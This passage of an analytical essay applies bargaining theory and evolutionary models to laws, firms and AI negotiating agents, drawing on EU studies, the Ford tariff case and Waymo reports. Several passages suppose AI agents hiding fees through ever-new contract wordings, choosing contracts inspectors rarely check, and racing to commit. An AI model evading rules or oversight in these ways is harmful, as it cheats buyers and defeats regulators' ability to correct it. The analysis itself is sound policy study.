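The deadline is at time 20, and changing plans at time *t* costs *t*. Suppose the existing firm is preparing to fight and the newcomer is preparing to enter. The existing firm would gain 3 by calling off the fight, so it will not do so after time 3. The newcomer would gain 10 by withdrawing, so it would still withdraw at time 9. The newcomer foresees that the existing firm can outlast it, so it stays out from the start.

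The existing firm does not have to prepare for a fight. The newcomer could gain at most 3 by entering, so it would not switch to entering after time 3. The existing firm would still find it worthwhile to fight an entry until time 5. It therefore gets 12 without either side paying to change its plans.

Caruana and Einav found that if both sides have the same switching costs, the side that gains less by giving way wins this kind of standoff. Their example is the contest between Boeing and Airbus to build a very large airliner. Both had committed resources to the project, but competition in that market would have hurt Boeing more because it already sold the 747, the closest substitute. Boeing withdrew, and Airbus launched the A380.

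When switching costs differ, which side gives way depends on how each side's gain from yielding compares with its own switching cost. Suppose a legislature and a company both ask for more in the two-demand game, so each would gain 1 by yielding. If switching at time *t* costs the legislature 3*t* and the company *t*, the legislature becomes committed after time 1/3 and the company only after time 1, so the company gives way. But if the deadlock hurts the legislature so much that it would gain 4 by yielding, it becomes committed only after time 4/3, and the legislature gives way instead. A law that is hard to change therefore does little to protect a government that is badly hurt by the deadlock.

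### Tests of the Schelling conjecture

In political science, the Schelling conjecture is the idea that constraints at home strengthen a negotiator. Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, tested it on 66 legislative decisions, using expert interviews about what each side wanted and how much it cared. They started from the Nash bargaining solution, without the weights it has in Young's model. This solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If two sides divide 10 and would otherwise get nothing, each gets 5. If one side would instead get 2 without an agreement, it gets 6.

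Schneider and colleagues treated a domestic constraint as a shift in this fallback position, and examined whether governments facing a powerful parliamentary committee on EU affairs did better. They compared this version with others that gave more weight to governments with more resources, or to those that cared more about an issue. The version based on how much governments cared predicted the outcomes best. They found that domestic constraints were not a particularly important source of bargaining power.

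Earlier studies of treaty negotiations had been more favourable to the conjecture. Schneider and colleagues report that these studies found governments that faced opposition at home to be more successful than those that did not. But success in such negotiations may simply mean preventing change. Before the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, for example, governments dropped about half of the issues in the draft to reach a consensus.

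The difference between treaties and ordinary laws makes sense, because a constraint helps a party only if the others need its consent. Each government has to ratify a treaty, but it can often be outvoted on a law. Suppose three governments divide 10 and any two of them can decide. If one government's parliament insists on at least 6, the other two governments can split the 10 and leave that government with nothing.

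Lundgren and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reform of the eurozone. Power resources mattered little, while governments were more successful if their positions were centrist or close to the European Commission's, especially when a qualified majority was enough.

A government with a veto may choose not to use it. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, start from the observation that EU member states with a veto usually support the Commission's proposals, even when they would prefer something closer to existing law. If the other side expects this support, the veto gives a government little leverage.

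The evidence suggests that constraints at home can help in negotiations that require everybody's consent, but it does not support a general advantage. Schneider and colleagues' main test compares the accuracy of predictions, so it does not measure how much a typical constraint helps. Parliaments with strong committees may also differ from others in ways that affect bargaining.

### Extending the argument to AI agents

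None of this research involved AI agents. The idea that law could make people the slow side in dealings with them is a conjecture that combines Schelling's argument about governments with the biologists' models of slow hosts. Schelling, Putnam and the biologists did not propose it, and the evidence from human negotiations supports it only by analogy.

The difference in speed is the least doubtful part. If a statute stays the same for five years and an agent revises its behaviour every week, the agent changes about 260 times as often, far above the ratio of 2 that the two-demand game requires.

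It is less clear that the agent would accommodate the law. An agent may be unable to learn from laws that courts rarely enforce against it, and the company that runs it may leave the market instead of accepting the terms. To keep the company in the market, the law has to let it earn at least as much as it could elsewhere, just as a host has to match what its symbionts could get if they left. Unlike a symbiont, the company can also ask for a different law.

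People may also come to depend on the agents. Suppose a city's hospitals use a company's agents to schedule operations, and the company threatens to withdraw them over a new safety rule. Each week without the agents could harm patients, while the company would lose only one customer. In Caruana and Einav's model, the city would probably give way despite its slow procedures. The city could improve its position by keeping another scheduling system ready, because it would then gain less by yielding.

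### Old laws and private deals

A law written before AI agents existed may commit people to a bad position. EU law, for example, generally lets consumers cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. This suits people who occasionally change their minds, but an agent that shops for thousands of customers could routinely order ten versions of a product and return nine. A small shop would have to keep giving refunds until the law changed, so the law's slowness would benefit the agent.

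Judges can sometimes adapt an old law without waiting for a new one. Many laws use broad terms such as "good faith" or "reasonable care", which a court can apply to conduct that no legislator foresaw. Lawmakers who want a durable rule could therefore set its purpose and leave the details to courts or regulators. But this makes the law harder to predict, and courts can rule only on the disputes that reach them.

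People can also lose a law's benefits through the terms of a deal that the law does not cover. Suppose a law guarantees buyers a repair service worth 3 to them but does not cover prices. If sellers respond by raising the price by 3, buyers are no better off than before. Individuals still have to bargain over the price themselves, and they may be the side that gives way quickly. In Young's model of bargaining conventions, a single member who responds to very few past deals can worsen the whole group's terms.

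Collective bargaining can make more of the deal inflexible. Putnam's account also covers unions whose members vote on an agreement. If members have to approve pay, hours and the use of AI agents together, an employer cannot simply recover in one part of the contract what it conceded in another. But the union has to prevent its members from making separate deals, and members have more reasons to reject a larger package.

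### When the law gives way

Legislatures can yield before the companies they regulate do. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes special duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Many of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment took effect on 27 July, six days earlier. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

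Postponement can make later deadlines less credible. Suppose a company loses 1 unit if it prepares on time and the deadline moves, but 4 units if it waits and the deadline holds. Waiting is worthwhile if the company thinks the chance of postponement is above 80%. Every postponement gives companies a reason to raise their estimates of that chance. If many of them wait, the legislature faces more pressure to postpone again, because enforcing the law on time would disrupt more businesses.

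The EU did not retreat on everything, since the same amendment bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The European Commission justified a delay partly because technical standards for the high-risk duties were not ready, and a legislature may reasonably postpone duties that companies do not yet know how to meet. The case shows that a law's timetable can change under pressure, but not that the EU would abandon the duties themselves. The pressure came from people and companies, not from AI agents that had learned to hold out.

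Governments have also broken rules that were meant to bind them. In the first years of the euro, 6 of its 12 members exceeded the agreed budget deficit limit of 3% of national output. *The Ratification Premium* describes how democratic leaders can get around constraints at home by making deals with other elites or by shaping policy to make it harder for voters to hold them accountable. A company that knows this may ignore a negotiator who claims to have no room for concessions.

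A mandate held by an independent body is harder to abandon quietly. New Zealand's government could not change the inflation target merely because it wanted a larger budget before an election. Governments could similarly give a regulator a fixed aim and make any change to it slow and public. This would help only if the aim were good, since a bad aim would be equally hard to change.

### When the other side gains by evasion

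Slowness puts legal institutions at a disadvantage when a company would rather evade a rule than comply with it. The interaction then resembles matching pennies, where the faster side repeatedly exploits gaps that the slower side has not yet closed.

The United States has charged a 25% tariff on imported cargo vans since the 1960s, but the tariff on passenger vehicles was only 2.5% when Ford began importing its Transit Connect vans from Turkey in 2009. Ford put inexpensive rear seats in vans it intended to sell as cargo vans and imported them as passenger vehicles. Contractors removed the seats after the vans cleared customs. This would save $4,500 on a van declared at $20,000. American customs officials ruled against the practice in 2013, and a federal appeals court agreed in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* in 2019. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's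 claims.

The tariff had stayed the same for decades, which gave Ford time to design a van around it. An AI agent could test many more ways around a law, and much faster. Suppose the seller's agent from the earlier example finds a new wording for its hidden fee, and courts now make it pay 10 in only a quarter of cases. Hiding the fee then earns it an average of 1.5 per sale. If the legislature needs three years to ban each wording and the agent needs a month to find another, the agent will be ahead for 36 months out of every 37.

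A law can reduce this advantage by prohibiting a result instead of a method. For example, it could require that buyers pay no more than the advertised price, however the seller words the contract. A regulator could then act against a new wording without waiting for the legislature. But someone still has to detect violations, and an agent that tries many contracts may find the ones inspectors are least likely to check.

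Penalties can also come too late to influence an agent. Ford's settlement came fifteen years after the first imports. An agent that chooses its wording based on the past month's profits would learn nothing from such a late penalty, although the company behind it might foresee the penalty and instruct the agent accordingly. To influence the agent directly, courts or regulators would have to respond within the month, even if the law they apply has not changed for decades.

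## Whether selection favours stubborn agents

A company that runs thousands of AI agents can copy the versions that earn the most and drop the rest. If agents that refuse to give way earn more, they may become common without anyone choosing to make agents stubborn. How common they become depends largely on whom they interact with.

### How far stubbornness spreads

Suppose agents from a single population meet at random and divide 10. Stubborn agents always claim *H*, which is more than 5. Responsive agents recognise them and take what is left, 10 − *H*. Two responsive agents take 5 each, and two stubborn agents get nothing. If a share $s$ of the population is stubborn, a stubborn agent and a responsive agent earn on average

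$$H(1-s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5(1-s) + (10-H)\,s$$

Stubborn agents earn more as long as their share $s$ is below $(H-5)/5$. Their share grows below this value and shrinks above it, so the population settles there. Everyone then averages $H(10-H)/5$.

| Stubborn agents' claim | Share of agents that are stubborn | Encounters without a deal | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
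| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

The first stubborn agent gets *H* every time. Its success attracts imitators, who get nothing when they meet each other. They spread until the advantage is gone, and everyone ends up with less than the 5 they had before. Claims also tend to rise. When a fifth of the population claims 6, a newcomer that claims 9 gets it from the four-fifths who yield and averages 7.2, well above the 4.8 that everyone else averages.

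The outcome is different if AI agents bargain only with people. Suppose a share $h$ of people refuse to yield and claim *H* themselves. Stubborn AI agents then earn more than responsive ones as long as $h$ is below the same threshold, $(H-5)/5$. They no longer meet each other, so collisions between them can't stop them from spreading. If fewer than a fifth of people refuse to yield to a claim of 6, all the agents eventually claim 6 and people do best by accepting 4. If more than a fifth refuse, the agents become responsive and refusal spreads among people instead.

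Fewer people are needed to make stubbornness a disadvantage if they insist on an even split. A stubborn agent gets nothing from them, while a responsive agent gets 5, as it would from anyone else. An agent that always claims *H* therefore averages less than 5 once these people make up more than $1 - 5/H$ of the population, which is one-sixth for a claim of 6 and four-ninths for a claim of 9. Real people are also more likely to refuse 1 than 4. If 10% refuse an offer of 4 and 60% refuse an offer of 1, an agent averages 5.4 by claiming 6 and only 3.6 by claiming 9.

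Many agents will deal with both people and other agents. If half of their partners are people who always yield, stubborn agents that claim 6 can make up 40% of all agents instead of 20%, because only half of their encounters are with other agents, which might also be stubborn.

### Fair and greedy stubbornness

Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, modelled a population of agents who bargain over how to split a sum. "Obstinate" agents make the same demand whoever they meet, while "sophisticated" agents adapt to what they expect their partner to do. Agents can recognise each other's strategies. When the size of the sum is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who demand at least half, and every stable outcome is an even split.

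This differs from the table because Ellingsen also allows agents that always claim exactly 5. Such an agent earns as much as a responsive one when no greedy agents are present, and a greedy agent gets nothing when paired with it. If more than half of the population always claims 5 and the rest are responsive, a greedy newcomer can get at most 10 from fewer than half of its partners, so it averages less than 5 and fails to spread. Ellingsen's stable populations are exactly these mixtures.

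The mixture in the model can still drift, though. While everybody earns 5, chance can raise the share of responsive agents until greedy demands become profitable again. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm*, simulated 100 agents who imitated successful members of their population and occasionally switched to a random strategy. Without responsive agents, the even split quickly took over and lasted. Adding responsive agents led to repeated episodes of disagreement and unequal demands. The results also depended on how often agents revised their strategies and how strongly they favoured the most successful ones.

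Responsive agents do well individually in this model, but they also make greed profitable. An agent that always claims 5 protects the rest of the population from greedy agents, and this doesn't lower its own payoff while there are no greedy agents.

Ellingsen found that this protection fails when the size of the sum is uncertain enough. Sophisticated agents then coexist with greedy obstinate ones, and some encounters end in conflict. A simple example suggests why. Suppose the sum is 8 or 12 with equal probability and only responsive agents can tell which in time. Two agents that always claim 5 get nothing from each other when the sum is 8, so they average 2.5 each. A responsive agent paired with one of them takes 3 or 7 and averages 5. Selection therefore works against always claiming 5. Once few such agents remain, an agent that always claims 7 can get 7 from nearly everyone.

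A different line of research starts from bargainers who hide whether they are willing to compromise. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) modelled bargaining in which either side might be an obstinate type with completely inflexible demands. A rational bargainer can imitate such a type and hold out, like a player with a reputation for never yielding. The model assumes that obstinate types exist and does not explain why.

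In *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, Abreu and Sethi (2003) assume that being rational reduces an agent's payoff, because it takes more sophistication than following a fixed rule. They prove that, however small this reduction is, a population is evolutionarily stable only if some of its agents follow fixed rules. For instance, if everyone is rational and always ends up with 5, an agent that always claims 5 gets the same deals without the reduction.

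The toughest agents do not necessarily win. Abreu and Sethi's stability condition also restricts which fixed types can coexist and how common they can be. In the earlier version of their paper, *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* (Abreu and Sethi, 2001), stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire sum, and fixed types are most common near those two extremes. The simpler models above show a similar pattern. Stubborn agents make up more than half of the population when they claim 5 and nothing is lost, a fifth when they claim 6, and four-fifths when they claim 9 and most of the sum is lost.

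### Agents with distorted aims

An agent can also become tougher without following a fixed demand if it responds to its partner but pursues an aim that differs from its real payoff, for example because it overestimates what it can earn. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) asked in *What to maximize if you must* whether selection would remove such distortions.

In their model, members of two large populations meet and choose actions that are best responses according to their own, possibly distorted, aims. The types with higher actual payoffs then become more common. The market with two sellers shows how a distortion can pay. Suppose the first seller is overconfident and expects the price to be higher by $t$ than it will be. It acts as if its profit were

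$$q_1(1 + t - q_1 - q_2)$$

If its rival is unbiased and can see the bias, the overconfident seller sells $(1+2t)/3$ while the rival sells $(1-t)/3$, and its actual profit is $(1+2t)(1-t)/9$. With $t = 0.25$ it sells 1/2 and earns 0.125, the same as a leader. Without the bias ($t = 0$) it would earn 0.111.

Heifetz and colleagues show that this works for nearly any kind of bias. Let $\pi_1$ be the first seller's actual profit. A small increase in its bias changes this profit at the rate

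$$\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial q_1}\,\frac{dq_1}{dt} + \frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial q_2}\,\frac{dq_2}{dt}$$

An unbiased seller has already chosen the best quantity given its rival's, so the first term is zero when $t = 0$. The second term is the effect of the rival's reply, and Heifetz and colleagues prove that it differs from zero in almost every game with continuous choices. In those games, a slight bias in one direction or the other helps against an unbiased partner, so selection never leaves only unbiased players.

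If both sellers are subject to selection, both become biased. In this market each would settle at $t = 0.2$, sell 0.4 and earn 0.08, which is 28% less than two unbiased sellers earn. But when the two sellers from the earlier example compete on price, overconfidence makes them less aggressive. The same kind of selection then raises both prices from about 0.67 to 0.73 and both profits from 0.444 to 0.463, at their customers' expense.

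The theorem does not cover games with a few separate options, such as the two-demand game, because a slight bias may leave a player's choice unchanged. As Heifetz and colleagues point out, it implies that in almost every game it does cover, a player gains by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from the player's own. A firm that sets its AI agent's objective is in a similar position, provided the other side can tell what the objective is.

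### Whether partners can recognise the type

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya examined this condition in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They studied a single population whose members may have any preferences and play a symmetric game with finitely many options. Heifetz and colleagues report that maximising one's real payoff is stable in this model if partners cannot observe preferences. An agent that pursues a different aim then lowers its own payoff without changing how others behave.

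If partners can observe preferences, the result changes, but selection does not simply favour toughness. In the prisoner's dilemma from the miser example, helping lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4. Players in a population that never helps earn nothing. Newcomers who recognise each other can help only their own kind and earn 3 in those encounters, so the population that never helps is not stable. *Evolution of Preferences* found that any symmetric equilibrium is unstable if players would earn more by all switching to the same alternative strategy. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), which extends the model to players from separate populations, therefore examines which outcomes survive rather than which preferences do.

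The quality of the information matters as well as its frequency. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, finds it surprising that an equilibrium can become unstable even if players only rarely get a signal that fully reveals the partner's preferences. Pardo shows that a strict equilibrium, in which each player has only one best response, remains stable if each signal is almost uninformative, even when players receive one in every encounter.

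A greedy stubborn agent needs much more frequent recognition, because it loses the deal whenever its partner fails to recognise it. Suppose the stubborn agent claims *H*, and responsive agents recognise it with probability *r* and otherwise claim 5. The first stubborn agent earns *rH* on average and everybody else earns 5, so it does better only if *r* is above $5/H$. Partners have to recognise it more than 83% of the time if it claims 6, and more than 56% of the time if it claims 9.

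Stubborn agents could be easier to recognise if they are software, since a partner may know which product it is dealing with or have records of how other copies behaved. But if stubbornness has a recognisable sign, other agents can gain by imitating it. Suppose a fifth of the population always claims 6. An agent that looks equally stubborn but gives way to truly stubborn partners gets 6 from four-fifths of the population and 4 from the rest, an average of 5.6, while a truly stubborn agent averages 4.8. As such imitators spread, partners have less reason to believe the sign.

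### A stubborn demand and a slow rate of change

Most of these models concern selection for what an agent demands or wants, and none shows that selection favours agents that change slowly. An agent that always claims 6 and one that revises its claim once a year may behave identically for months, but only the second will eventually adjust if partners stop yielding.

The models of the Red King effect do not show that selection favours stubborn agents either, because they compare populations whose rates of change are fixed. Gokhale and Traulsen explicitly assume that strategies evolve much faster than the rates of evolution do. They add that selection could also act on the rate, but leave open what would happen then.

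The benefit of slowness goes to the whole population, but each agent bears its own losses from holding out. Suppose 1,000 agents deal with people who respond to the average agent. Each agent that holds firm loses 100 in failed deals, and every agent gains 10,000 if people eventually yield. One firm agent raises the chance that people yield by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, this brings the agent 10 and the population as a whole 10,000, so the agent has a net loss of 90 from holding firm.

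A quick member of a slow population does better than its neighbours. While both sides hold out for the larger share, it accepts the smaller one and avoids the collisions. When the other side begins to yield, it switches to the larger demand before its neighbours do. Selection within the population therefore favours quick adapters, even though the population as a whole would do better without them. Veller and colleagues made a similar point about species with long generations.

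A slow individual could keep the benefit if its partner responds to that individual alone, as symbionts do in Damore and Gore's model when they spend their lives inside one host. A supplier that deals with one buyer's agent every week is in a similar position, because it learns about that agent rather than the average agent.

In the other situation, which is common with AI agents but rare in nature, one company gives many agents the same instructions. If it runs 400 of the 1,000 agents, holding firm raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points. Each of its agents gains 4,000 from this and gives up 100. The company captures enough of the benefit to make patience worthwhile, but a firm with a single agent does not. So selection for slowness seems more likely in a market with a few large developers than in one with many small ones.

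### What designers and buyers select

Selection among commercial agents works largely through the developers who decide what to train for and the buyers who decide which product to use. Their choices depend on what they measure, so a buyer who looks only at completed deals will overestimate the value of toughness.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed a large competition between autonomous negotiating agents and rated each agent's dominance (how assertive and competitive it was). Among negotiations that ended in a deal, dominant agents earned more points, but they and their partners created less value together. The study concludes that dominant tactics still work between AI agents, particularly for getting a larger share of a deal.

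That comparison leaves out the negotiations that failed. Suppose a dominant agent gets 6 from each deal, while a milder one gets 5 and reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations. If a failed negotiation is worth zero, the milder agent averages 4.5 per negotiation, so the dominant one does better only if it reaches a deal more than 75% of the time. A buyer with no other supplier would probably count a failed negotiation as worse than zero.

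Other experiments suggest that deal failures can be substantial. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites a study by Abdelnabi and colleagues in which GPT-4's rate of successful deals fell significantly when greedy or adversarial agents took part. It also cites Kirshner and colleagues, who found that language models in supply-chain bargaining resembled people but were more inclined to agree, which made the outcomes more efficient and less equal. Stubbornness would be profitable against agents with that inclination.

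A better price does not always come with a lower chance of a deal. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), some GPT models achieved higher scores with slightly lower deal rates, while Gemini models often improved on both. Most models also closed more deals with opponents from their own series, whereas two copies of a greedy, stubborn agent would close fewer. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

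Buyers may care more about an agent's negotiating skill than its stubbornness. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared language models with a theoretical benchmark in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both. It measured how often agents agreed, how long they took and how much of the possible gain remained after the delay. More capable models realised more of the gain and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off than no deal. A developer that improves these abilities can offer buyers better results without making the agent more stubborn.

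Some developers build inflexibility into their agents for reasons that have little to do with winning a standoff. In the freight system that *Anchor-and-Resume Concession* proposes, a fixed procedure computes every price and the language model only writes the messages, so a trucking company's agent cannot persuade the language model to concede. The system still makes concessions, but it follows a rule that stays the same during the negotiation. A partner that works out the rule could exploit any concessions it gives to those who wait.

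*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) uses a design better suited to testing selection. It places language models in simulated freight markets with three fixed rivals on the same side, and reports how often each agent finds a match and how much it earns. Comparing agents in the same market separates skill from lucky market conditions. To test selection, researchers would also have to let buyers replace their agents repeatedly and observe whether tough agents keep their advantage as they become more common. The calculation at the start predicts that tough agents would lose this advantage unless they deal mostly with partners who yield.

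### Driverless cars that stopped giving way

People learned to exploit the caution of Waymo's driverless taxis, and the designers changed the cars. Eschaton's *About That Safety Thing* (2025), a blog post, quotes a press report that the cars used to be the most polite on the road. They waited at stop signs when another car arrived at the same time, and they let other drivers in. According to the report, they now bend traffic laws and are less patient with pedestrians.

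SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) likewise describes the software as somewhat more aggressive and human-like than when the service began. But the cars still do not move if somebody is too close, and some people take advantage of this. In January a man in San Francisco blocked a car and punched at its windows for about six minutes with three passengers inside. The car drove off when he got distracted and stepped far enough away.

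These accounts fit the idea that designers select for assertiveness when others exploit caution, but they are journalism and do not establish why Waymo changed its software. Safety could be another reason, since a less hesitant car could be safer as well as harder to exploit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. Other drivers seemed to be at fault in most of the crashes, but when the Waymo did make a mistake, it was almost always too cautious. In one case, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane, and an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck.

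The cars also differ from the stubborn agents in the models, because an assertive car moves forward to claim its turn but brakes if the other driver keeps coming. This works against drivers who cannot tell what it will do, or who would rather not find out. A driver who has learned that it always brakes can still push in. No sensible company would build a car that never brakes. If going first at a junction is worth 1 and a crash is worth −10,000, such a car gains only if fewer than about one in 10,000 other drivers refuse to yield.

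Regulators can also select against machines that fail to yield. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California banned the cars from its freeways after a string of incidents, including one in which a Waymo tried to pass a police car that was deliberately holding back traffic. Hogan attributes this to software that could not interpret an unusual situation, not to deliberate assertiveness. Still, a company that makes its cars pushier risks losing access to a whole road network after a few conspicuous failures to yield.

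### Races to commit

If the side that commits first gets the larger share, both sides have a reason to hurry. Writers on AI safety call this a commitment race. They worry that AI agents might bind themselves to demands before they understand the situation, because waiting would let another agent commit first.

The decision to commit can itself resemble the two-demand game with *x* = 1.5. Committing corresponds to asking for more, and two agents that both wait settle for 1.5 each. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits a third of the time. In one encounter out of nine, both commit, like Schelling's letter writers. Each agent averages 1.33, less than the 1.5 it would get if neither could commit.

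Hurrying also means choosing a demand with less information. Suppose two agents divide 10, and the first does not know whether the second could get 1 or 4 elsewhere, which are equally likely. If the first agent commits now, it does best by claiming 6, which the second will accept in either case. If it finds out first, it can claim 9 or 6 accordingly, for an average of 7.5. But if the second agent commits while the first is still finding out, the first gets only 1, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below about 23%. In a fast enough race, agents would commit without finding out, and some would make demands that their partners can never accept.

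Heifetz and colleagues' result about delegates gives the argument some formal support, because it shows that almost every game with continuous choices creates an incentive to distort an agent's aims. It also shows how the race could end in the two-seller market, where both sellers earn 0.08 instead of 0.111. But the result assumes that partners observe the distortion and respond to it. A company that can easily rewrite its agent's instructions may find it hard to convince anyone that the agent's demand is final.

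The race also depends on agents accommodating whatever the other side has committed to. Ellingsen's fair obstinate agents always insist on an even split, so a partner that commits to 6 first loses the deal. Developers could give agents a similar rule, letting them negotiate normally but refuse demands for more than a fair share. The rule would have to be slow to change, because an agent that abandoned it after a few failed deals would invite more demands.

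Refusing unfair demands would work best where both sides agree on what is fair. In the models, the obvious fair share is 5 out of 10. But if one company put up 60% of the money for a joint project and the other did half the work, the first company's agent might insist on 6 and the second's on 5. Each would refuse the other's demand as unfair, and they would never reach a deal.
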